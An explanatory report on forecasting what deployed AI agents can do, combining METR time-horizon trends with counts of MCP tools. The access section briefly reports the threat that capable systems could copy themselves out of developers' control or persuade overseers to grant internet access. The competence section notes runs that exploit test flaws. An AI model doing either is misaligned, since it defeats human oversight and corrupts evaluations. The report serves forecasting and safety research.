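# Forecasting what deployed AI agents can do from trends in models and in tool access

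## Model competence, access and deployed capability

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, searching a database or sending a message. What a deployed agent can do depends on its model's competence and on the tools, data and permissions it can access. Both change over time, but most forecasts extrapolate only model competence, using tests in a fixed environment, where the tasks, tools and permissions stay the same while the models change.

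Suppose an employee of a small firm asks a model to settle last month's invoice from a printing company. With only a chat window, the model can explain how to check an invoice against an order, draft a polite email to the supplier and list the steps of a bank transfer. It cannot settle the invoice because it has no access to the invoice and no way to move money. The firm then connects the same model, without retraining it, to its mailbox, ledger and payment system. The model finds the invoice in the mailbox, compares the amount and bank details with the ledger, deducts a deposit the firm has already paid, pays the remainder and records the payment.

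Partial access would have helped less than one might expect, because a task usually needs all of its connections. With the mailbox and the ledger but no payment system, the agent can prepare the transfer, but a person still has to send it to pay the invoice.

### What an agent consists of

The core of an AI agent is a language model, a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and scores every token that could come next. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify the model with this function alone and treat everything around it as background conditions. The function only scores tokens, so it cannot by itself take an action such as opening a mailbox.

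The scaffold, which many engineers now call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it prompts, memory, tools and a loop to act in. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four necessary parts: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a way to manage what the model sees; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check on results, that does not depend on the model following instructions. In the invoice case, the scaffold sends the model the employee's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model writes a request to search the mailbox. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the model's next input and calls the model again, repeating this process until the job is done or a limit is reached.

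The choice of scaffold can change an agent's benchmark score a good deal. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared scaffolds on realistic work tasks with ten models and found none that came first with all ten. An agent's benchmark score therefore describes the model and scaffold together, even where the published table names only the model.

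A tool is a function that the model can call through the scaffold. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, gives the examples of editing files, querying databases, controlling devices and calling other programs. Some tools serve one purpose, such as looking up an entry in a ledger. General-purpose tools, such as a web browser or a command line, let the model reach many systems without a dedicated connection to each.

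An integration is a working connection between an agent and an outside system such as a mailbox, a database or a bank account. A payment tool without a valid login does not count as an integration because it cannot move money.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for such connections, which Anthropic released in November 2024. Its specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), distinguishes the host (the AI application the employee uses), the clients (connectors inside that application) and the servers, which offer data, message templates and tools. The maker of the firm's accounting software can write one server that any application supporting the protocol can use. The standard also has features for restricting access. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that in the July 2026 version, a server can answer a call by asking for more input, so a payment tool could require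 the employee's confirmation before it sends anything. Each request also carries the tool's name in its header, which a company's gateway can use to allow reading the ledger but block changes to it.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) sets out terms that separate what a system has learned from what its surroundings let it do. The paper was written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to help decide when an AI system needs an audit. Its terms can be used in forecasting with little change.

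Their central term is affordance, meaning a resource or opportunity in the environment through which a system can affect the world, such as internet access or the firm's payment system. They define capability relative to a set of affordances.

Absolute capabilities are all the behaviours that a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. Conversation is an absolute capability of a trained chatbot even if nobody has loaded it onto a computer. Contextual capabilities are what the system could do with the affordances it has now. If a system has learned to browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is one of its absolute capabilities but not a contextual one. Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones and whatever the system could do with affordances that it could eventually obtain from its current state. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model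 that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. It could find an online calculator, so adding the numbers is one of its reachable capabilities.

In the chat window, settling the invoice is only an absolute capability of the model. It becomes a contextual capability once the firm connects the three systems. Settling the invoice would have been reachable if the firm had connected only the mailbox and the finance manager would have set up the other two connections in response to an email from the agent.

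The line between contextual and reachable is less firm than the definitions suggest. An agent with a browser needs a few seconds to get to a calculator, and whether that still counts as "right now" is a matter of judgment. In long tasks, an agent may install software or sign up for a service, so a forecaster has to choose a rule. A reasonable one is to count a tool as accessible if the agent can get to it during the task without anyone granting it anything new.

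Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capability and affordances as orthogonal, meaning that either can change without the other. Training changes what a system has learned, while decisions about deployment, guardrails and security change what it can reach. When a developer trains a model on a fixed body of text, its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal while its contextual capabilities hardly change, since all it can do during training is make predictions about the text. Connecting a finished model to a mailbox increases its contextual and reachable capabilities without changing its absolute capabilities.

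Contextual capability can grow while the model stays the same. An analyst who tracked only the firm's model would have recorded no change in the month when the model began to pay invoices.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, makes a similar distinction. It lists skill at using tools as a model capability and access to tools as a model affordance. It also commits developers to test a model under conditions that match its expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access.

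Capability and access are defined independently, but their trends may still be correlated. Sharkey and colleagues expect a positive correlation at high levels of capability, because very capable systems are more attractive to thieves and better able to copy themselves out of a developer's control. Such a system might also persuade its overseers to grant it internet access, even if it started with only a text terminal. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a later Apollo Research report, describes a more ordinary mechanism in which owners give systems wider access as they become more useful, because the economic reasons to do so grow stronger. A firm that has watched a model reconcile its accounts for six months without a mistake is presumably more willing to connect it to the payment system. If access usually spreads this way, the two trends share a cause, and a forecaster cannot extrapolate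 them independently.

The system's boundary is also hard to draw. Sharkey and colleagues count system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's request) and searchable document stores as parts of the system, so changing them can change its absolute capabilities. A new tool usually comes with written instructions, so installing it widens access and, by their accounting, may also raise absolute capability. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary as largely a convention and suggest that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of a model may count as part of the model. For a trend over several years, keeping the boundary in the same place matters more than where it is drawn, because a forecaster who moves it partway through will attribute the effect of better scaffolds first to access and then to competence.

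### From capabilities to quantities

Sets of behaviours are hard to extrapolate, so a forecast needs numbers that can rise or fall. The four below are an illustrative notation that isn't based on a published standard.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Model competence (p) | The chance that a model completes a task when everything the task needs is within reach |
| Access (a) | The share of a defined set of tasks for which an agent has the working tools, data and permissions it needs; for a single task, the chance that it has them |
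| Deployed capability (D) | The share of a defined set of tasks that agents could complete with the access they actually have |
| Delegation (u) | The share of the tasks an agent could complete that people actually hand to it |

Model competence, p, is narrower than absolute capability. Absolute capability allows "any hypothetical set of affordances", which would include a telephone line to a willing accountant, and with that almost any model could get an invoice paid. Model competence is defined with only the affordances the task needs. It is a probability because, as Harding and Sharadin stress, one success may be luck, and evidence of an ability has to come from a range of cases. They also distinguish competence from performance. An expert on Ming vases who misjudges one in bad light has not lost the skill, and a model that fails under a clumsy prompt may likewise still be competent.

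Access covers both affordances and permissions, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* treats separately. An agent may be able to open and read a social media site but lack permission to post there, or it may have permission but no connection to the site. Either gap prevents it from posting, so a measure of access counts both the same way. The gaps may close at very different speeds, though, because the connection depends on software and permission depends on somebody's consent.

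Deployed capability (D) is roughly contextual capability expressed as a number. Suppose the firm lists 100 routine finance tasks (the figures are invented). Its agent has everything it needs for 40 of them, so a is 40%. It would complete 30 of those 40, so p is 75% and D is 30%. The staff hand over 12 of the 30, so u is 40%. The firm then connects the payment system, which gives the agent what it needs for 20 more tasks, and it would complete 15 of these. D rises to 45% with the same model. If the staff still hand over only the same 12 tasks, u falls to about 27% and the firm's output does not change.

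That last case is why forecasts have to separate what an agent could do from what people give it to do. Records of use show only the latter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice. Its evidence comes largely from Claude Code, where the 99.9th percentile length of uninterrupted turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across new model releases, whereas growth from model capability alone should have produced jumps.

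Anthropic also compares its figure of about 42 minutes for these turns with an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR. METR puts Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that take a person that long. As Anthropic itself warns, the comparison proves little. METR's figure measures human working time, while Anthropic's measures how long the agent ran. An agent that finished a five-hour job in 42 minutes would produce both figures even if there were no overhang. The smooth rise is better evidence, but improvements in the product could account for part of it.

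This sort of overhang can come from low access as well as from low delegation. When Anthropic had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped on its own, missing credentials, tokens or access made up 12% of the reasons and requests for approval 11%. Missing credentials are plainly an access problem, but approvals are harder to classify. If the firm's payment system requires the employee to click for every transfer, one analyst may say that the agent completes the task with a little supervision, and another that it lacks permission to complete it. They will report different values of D for the same office, so a forecast has to state which human steps it allows.

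There appears to be no standard model for combining a trend in p with a trend in a. The obvious start is to multiply the two, but this goes wrong if the tasks within agents' reach are systematically easier or harder for models than the rest. It is also unclear whether a trend from a fixed environment overstates or understates what deployed agents can do. A test with frozen tools misses part of the growth where access is widening, but a test that supplies every tool overstates what agents can do in real offices that lack some of them. Much of the uncertainty comes from the lack of good data on access. Benchmarks repeatedly measure something close to p, whereas the public figures on access are mostly counts of tools and software downloads, which do not measure the share of tasks for which an agent has everything it needs.

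## The trend in model competence

The longest series of measurements of model competence began with METR's March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The paper proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50%. Models often get close to the 100% maximum on an ordinary benchmark within a year or two, but a time horizon has no upper limit, so the series can continue for as long as somebody can make longer tasks.

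### How to measure a time horizon

The method starts with a set of tasks, which numbered 170 in the 2025 paper. Sixty-six are single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Most of the others take between one minute and 30 hours, and seven machine learning research tasks take eight hours each. One task that takes about an hour is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from examples. One eight-hour task is to get a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

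People then attempt the tasks while being timed. Kwa and colleagues used professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average and made over 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task, L, is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Nine months later, one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR that the two averages differ by about 25%. Twenty-one tasks had no human timings, so the researchers estimated their lengths.

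Next, agents attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on every task, and a program scored each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, the pass mark is roughly what a competent person achieves. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new estimates, the organisation now does six runs per task, then searches for runs that earned their score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

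Success falls as tasks get longer. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. The researchers therefore fit an S-shaped curve for each model:

p(L) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log₂(H/L)))

H is the time horizon and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks lengthen. When L equals H, the logarithm is zero, so p is one half. Doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b).

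The last step is to plot each model's H against its release date on a logarithmic scale and draw a straight line through the points. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth:

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the starting date, t is the time since then and d is the doubling time. METR fits each model's curve without using its release date, so the exponential trend is not built into the method. For models from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a linear or a hyperbolic trend. It also considered a curve that levels off, but because there was no slowdown in the data, small changes in the points would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

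### From a horizon to a probability

A forecast of deployed capability needs p for particular tasks, so it needs b as well as H. Two published horizons for the same model are enough to work it out. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and putting that into the first formula gives

b = ln 4 / log₂(H₅₀/H₈₀) ≈ 1.39 / log₂(H₅₀/H₈₀)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reports METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is about 5.5, and its base-2 logarithm is 2.45, which gives a b of 0.56. Across the models in the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts b between about 0.54 and 0.69. A b of 0.4 would require an 80% horizon 11 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

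With GPT-5's values, the curve gives success rates of nearly 90% on ten-minute tasks, about two thirds on one-hour tasks and about a quarter on eight-hour tasks.

Differences between models in the slope, b, are probably not very informative. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. On 11 of their 12 measures, a single slope shared by all the models predicted held-out results better than a separate slope for each model. The 80% horizon is also less informative than it looks. As the author writing for METR explains, a two-parameter curve cannot fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

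Together, the two formulas imply that for a task of fixed length, the logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p), rises by b with every doubling of H. If b is 0.56, models go from completing a task 50% of the time to completing it 80% of the time after about two and a half doublings. That takes 17 months if H doubles every seven months and nine months if it doubles every 3.6. Reaching 99% would take about eight doublings by the same calculation, but nobody has the data to check this. METR's author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

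The success rate p(L) mostly describes what share of tasks of length L a model can do, rather than its chance of success on each attempt. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. An agent that fails to reconcile a certain kind of invoice in March will therefore probably fail on it again in April, and running it five times will help less than the formula suggests.

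The formula also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the shape of the relationship from the data. They found it close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The finding mainly changes the estimates for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. It also matters for forecasts, because the relationship may have other flat or steep stretches among tasks longer than any yet tested, where doubling H would mean a different gain in p.

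In a small test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. L is therefore the time a capable newcomer would need. Horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, but suppose for illustration that GPT-5's curve for software applied to finance. A firm whose bookkeeper clears up a supplier's query in 30 minutes might expect the agent to succeed 78% of the time. If a newcomer would need two and a half hours, the better estimate is 48%.

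### The doubling time since 2019

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. By March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about an hour, so the horizon had doubled about every seven months. The current version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, which adds OpenAI's o3 at 110 minutes, puts the doubling time at 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Even then, o3 lay above the long-run trend line by a margin that is hard to attribute to chance.

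METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, re-estimated the series after adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The doubling time depends on both the period and the tasks:

| Task set | Models included | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 170 tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 | 166 to 240 |
| Original 170 tasks | 2023 to late 2025 | 165 | 129 to 211 |
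| Revised 228 tasks | 2023 to late 2025 | 131 | 107 to 161 |
| Original 170 tasks | 2024 to late 2025 | 109 | none published |
| Revised 228 tasks | 2024 to late 2025 | 89 | none published |

The revised tasks shortened the estimated doubling time because they lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considers the revised set better overall, but changing only some of the tasks changed the estimated doubling time by a fifth, which suggests that the doubling time is not known precisely.

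In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. (METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment, where a single right answer is harder to define.)

The growth of horizons does seem to have sped up, but most of the change came around 2024, and these figures alone are weak evidence of any further acceleration in 2026. The doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is roughly half the original seven months, but the seven-month figure is an average that goes back to 2019. For models since 2024, the original tasks gave almost exactly the same doubling time as the recent figure, and the revised tasks gave a somewhat shorter one.

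The faster rate may also be specific to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. In those fields a program can check the answer, so developers can train models directly on whether they get it right. WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models no external tools, showed no such acceleration, but a change would have been hard to detect with only about a year of earlier data. The doubling time for software may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly agents will improve at handling invoices.

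Joining horizons from different task sets into one line would also be a mistake. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours on the 228 tasks. An increase from 12 hours to 27 hours in November would imply a doubling time of seven or eight months, about twice what Kinniment and colleagues report. Either the new tasks are harder for models than old ones of the same length, or the 12-hour estimate was too high, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

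### Error bars and saturation

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws tasks and runs at random from the ones it has, with repeats, and refits the curve, doing this thousands of times. The intervals are wide for recent models. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The author writing for METR says they have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Published estimates for o3 range from 78 to 121 minutes, depending on the version of the tasks and the software that ran them.

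The doubling time is more certain than any of these levels. If a task set happens to be easy for models of its length, all their horizons come out too high together, and the slope of the line barely changes. An error in H₀ also does limited damage to a forecast. Take the date when models reach a horizon of 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, that is 2.6 doublings away, so it would arrive around September 2027 with a doubling time of 3.6 months and in mid-2028 with one of seven months. If the true starting point were half as high, each date would move back by one doubling time. An error in d, by contrast, grows with every doubling. (This is arithmetic on the formula; the original paper's extrapolation gave a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031.)

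METR's method treats human task times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November 2026, allowed for failed attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

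Multiplying every task's length by the same number shifts all the points on the logarithmic plot up or down together and leaves the slope unchanged. A proportional error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR overstated the lengths of longer tasks by a larger factor, so that true time rose only as the 0.9 power of recorded time, the real doubling time would be about 11% longer than the measured one.

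Such errors are possible because the timings are least reliable for long tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could also bias the slope of the trend line. The author writing for METR thinks the long-run slope is reliable because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, but agrees with a colleague that poor estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

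The newest points are the least reliable because the newest models complete nearly every task. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need many tasks that it fails. Without them, the curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest tasks in the set, and where it crosses depends on a handful of results. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

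New tasks solve the problem for a while, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialists' work and easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. If horizons keep doubling every few months, the tasks will have to get longer at the same rate.

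Saturation can make a model look better or worse than it is, and a forecaster who treats the latest estimate as exact will mistake noise for a change in trend. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Less than two months later, after an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, that forecast already seemed much too conservative to Cotra, who still did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

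### Fixed tasks and changing scaffolds

Within one version of the test, every model gets the same tasks, instructions, working environment and scoring. The people who set the times generally get the same instructions and affordances as the agents. The tasks are self-contained, so nobody has to ask someone else for a password. Access is therefore close to 100% by design, and the success rate measures p fairly directly.

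METR chooses a scaffold for each new model by first trying the model on a small, separate set of tasks. The scaffold may be a simple general-purpose one or a commercial product such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. METR also makes adjustments to remove spurious failures. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but because the scaffold changes, some of the growth on the plot may come from better scaffolds.

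The contribution is hard to isolate. When METR moved to new evaluation software, it ran five models on the original tasks under both the old and the new set-up. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78 minutes, and the underlying drops in success were statistically significant for both. On the revised tasks, the same change made almost no difference to the three models that METR compared. Differences as large as those for GPT-4o and o3 are small compared with growth from two seconds to many hours, but they are large enough to affect a doubling time based on two years of data. The set-up also varies across the revised series, because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed considerable changes to the way the scaffold calls tools.

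Some of the growth comes from models getting better at using the tools they already have. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs from a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and from o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1 had done so in 2 of 32. The comparison is rough because o1's failures came from harder tasks, but it suggests how agents can do more each year with the same tools, for example by trying another query when a mailbox search fails.

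The main danger in a joint forecast is counting the same improvement twice. METR's doubling time already reflects better scaffolds and better use of tools, so a forecaster who adopts it and then adds a bonus for a more capable browser scaffold will overstate the growth of deployed capability.

### Indices that combine many benchmarks

Time horizons come from a few hundred software and research tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach, combining results from many benchmarks. Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time, since early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. But if enough models have been tested on more than one benchmark, a statistical method can place all the models on one scale, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different exams with some questions in common.

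The equation looks much like METR's:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated these values from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. Unlike METR's method, this one estimates difficulty from the models' own scores, so nobody has to time a person, but the results don't translate directly into hours.

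On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Growth was close to a straight line even though the equation does not use dates, which supports the idea that competence has risen steadily across a wide range of tests.

To make the units easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons. The horizon in minutes is about exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the capability score, and the fit explains 85% of the variation. An improvement of 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies the horizon by 7.6 annually. Ho and colleagues describe this as a doubling time of around five months, although their formula gives about four. Across the interval for annual growth, the formula gives doubling times of 3.4 to 5 months.

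This is close to METR's 131 days for models since 2023, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The number 3.69 comes from METR's horizons, so converting the index into hours largely reproduces METR's own growth rate. The comparison does show that the index and the horizon rise together, which matters because the index draws on many tests besides software engineering. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate each model's general ability without converting it into human time. Their results, suitably rescaled, almost matched METR's published curve, so someone who doubts that task length is a good measure of difficulty can still accept the shape of the trend.

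A single index score does not show how much models specialise. Claude models did better than expected from their index scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have scored well on them yet.

The index is less suitable than METR's test for separating competence from access. Ho and colleagues say that different models in the index's external data generally had different scaffolds on the same benchmark. The mix of benchmarks also changes over time. The index covers more kinds of work than METR's tasks but holds less of the environment fixed.

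Epoch AI, where Ho works, now maintains a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that these two models topped it in November 2026. The index also provides the best evidence of a recent acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 18 months before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding also concerns only one company, so it does not necessarily conflict with the steadier growth in METR's horizons for public models.

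Converting index scores into hours becomes riskier as models move beyond the range in which Ho and colleagues fitted the line. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons converted this way with those OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies, and found the converted horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Much of that gap may reflect the difference between test tasks and real work, but a forecast that starts from an index score also includes the conversion error. METR's direct measurements are a better starting point for estimating p on tasks of a known length, and the index can help check whether the trend extends beyond software.

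## The trend in access to tools

Nobody has measured access the way METR measures time horizons, by applying one method to one set of tasks as new systems appear. The closest thing is a count of public tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked the tools on public MCP servers from the protocol's release in November 2024 to February 2026, and found that their number grew 36-fold in 13 months. That is much faster than time horizons have grown, but we can infer little from it about *a*, the share of tasks for which an agent has everything it needs.

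### Stein's count of public tools

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 73,338 candidate servers from the code-sharing site GitHub, the MCP server marketplace Smithery, and two well-known lists. Stein removed duplicates and any project with no stars (a star is a user's bookmark or sign of approval). Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the remaining descriptions to check that each project was a server and to list its tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, or about nine tools per server.

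The same model sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or make plans, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. An agent that settles an invoice uses a perception tool to search the mailbox and an action tool to pay. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning labelled 100 items each and agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time.

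To estimate use, Stein collected monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python software. Only 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools, had matching download figures.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | about 4,888 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Monthly downloads of servers | 0.08 million (January 2025) | 14 million |
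| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools' share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |

By these figures, the number of tools doubled about every two and a half months and downloads about every seven and a half weeks. Both started from almost nothing, though, because the protocol was only two months old in January 2025. The early tool counts are also approximate. Stein read each server's description only once and dated its tools by when the server was created, so a tool added in September 2025 to a server from January counts as a January tool. This makes the growth look slower than it was. Servers deleted before Stein collected the data are missing, which makes the growth look faster.

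Action tools made up only 36% of published tools, so their 65% share of downloads reflects what people chose to install. Most of the increase in that share came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Among servers from registered companies, the share of action tools rose even more, from 21% to 71%.

However, the shares depend on a strong assumption. Download figures exist only for servers, not for individual tools, so Stein treated each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A server with eight action tools and two perception tools therefore adds four times as much to the action total as to the perception total, even if agents only ever use it to read. A few servers also dominate the figures (13 accounted for 79% of all NPM downloads), so a change in the popularity of one or two browser tools could move the overall share substantially. The shift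 towards action is probably real, given its size, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service had 18% of the tools but only 5% of the downloads. Part of this gap comes from the download data, since most people who install packages from NPM and PyPI are developers. On Smithery, which counts uses and includes servers that run remotely, the IT share was about 80%.

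### Why a count of tools does not measure access

Access is a share of tasks, so a forecaster has to work out which tasks the tools serve. Stein attempted this with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in their jobs. The model assigned each tool to the one task, out of 18,796, that it fitted best. At least one tool went to 2,060 of the tasks, or 11%, and ten or more went to 766. (Stein's next sentence refers to 1,874 tasks, or 10%, and does not explain the difference.)

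The 11% is not an estimate of a. Many of the other tasks are physical, such as cleaning a building or repairing a machine, and no software connection would let an agent do them. Stein treats the matched tasks as the computer-based ones, but this makes coverage of computer-based work 100% by definition. Stein also assigns each tool to only one task, which understates the reach of a spreadsheet tool that might help with hundreds. The assignments are unreliable at this level of detail, where two models agreed less than 70% of the time, so Stein bases the main findings on 12 broad categories of work.

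Most new tools do something that an existing tool already does. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code of 124,267 servers and grouped them by function. The 953,172 tools they could place fell into 58,915 capabilities, an average of 16 tools each. Overall, 98.5% of tools had at least one alternative. For example, 18 tools send an email through Gmail, and an agent that has one of them cannot do anything new after its owner installs the other 17.

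*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) seems to contradict this. It found no near-duplicates by different authors among 2,766 tools from 195 working servers. But Afsar compared the wording of the tools' descriptions, and two programmers can describe the same function in different words. The sample was also much smaller, so it was less likely to include two tools for the same job. Access depends on what tools do, so the grouping by Tang and colleagues is the better guide, although it is imperfect. In a check of 200 tools, 85% of the pairs in the same group were comparable.

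Tang and colleagues also report that 85% of tools serve fields other than software development, while Stein's figure for software is 67%. Much of the difference probably arises because Stein has one category for all IT work, whereas Tang and colleagues separate software development from infrastructure, data, security, AI and the web. Neither figure measures the share of a field's tasks that an agent can reach.

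Another problem with downloads is that they count installations, not the times an agent calls a tool. A company that sets up its coding agent on a new virtual machine every morning may add a download each day, while a copy that serves an office for a year counts once. Servers that run remotely need no download, and they are becoming more common. Afsar found that remote-only servers rose from 42.6% to 49.7% of those in the official MCP registry between 14 July and 22 August 2026. If that continues, downloads will cover a shrinking share of the tools in use.

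All of these counts omit private integrations. If a firm's programmer connects its agent to the firm's ledger, the agent gains access but no public figure changes. The download figures also omit the ready-made connectors inside products such as Claude and ChatGPT. Stein calls the results a lower bound on the actions available to agents, which is right in that they leave out private tools. But the same count far overstates what a typical agent can do, because no agent has more than a tiny fraction of the public tools.

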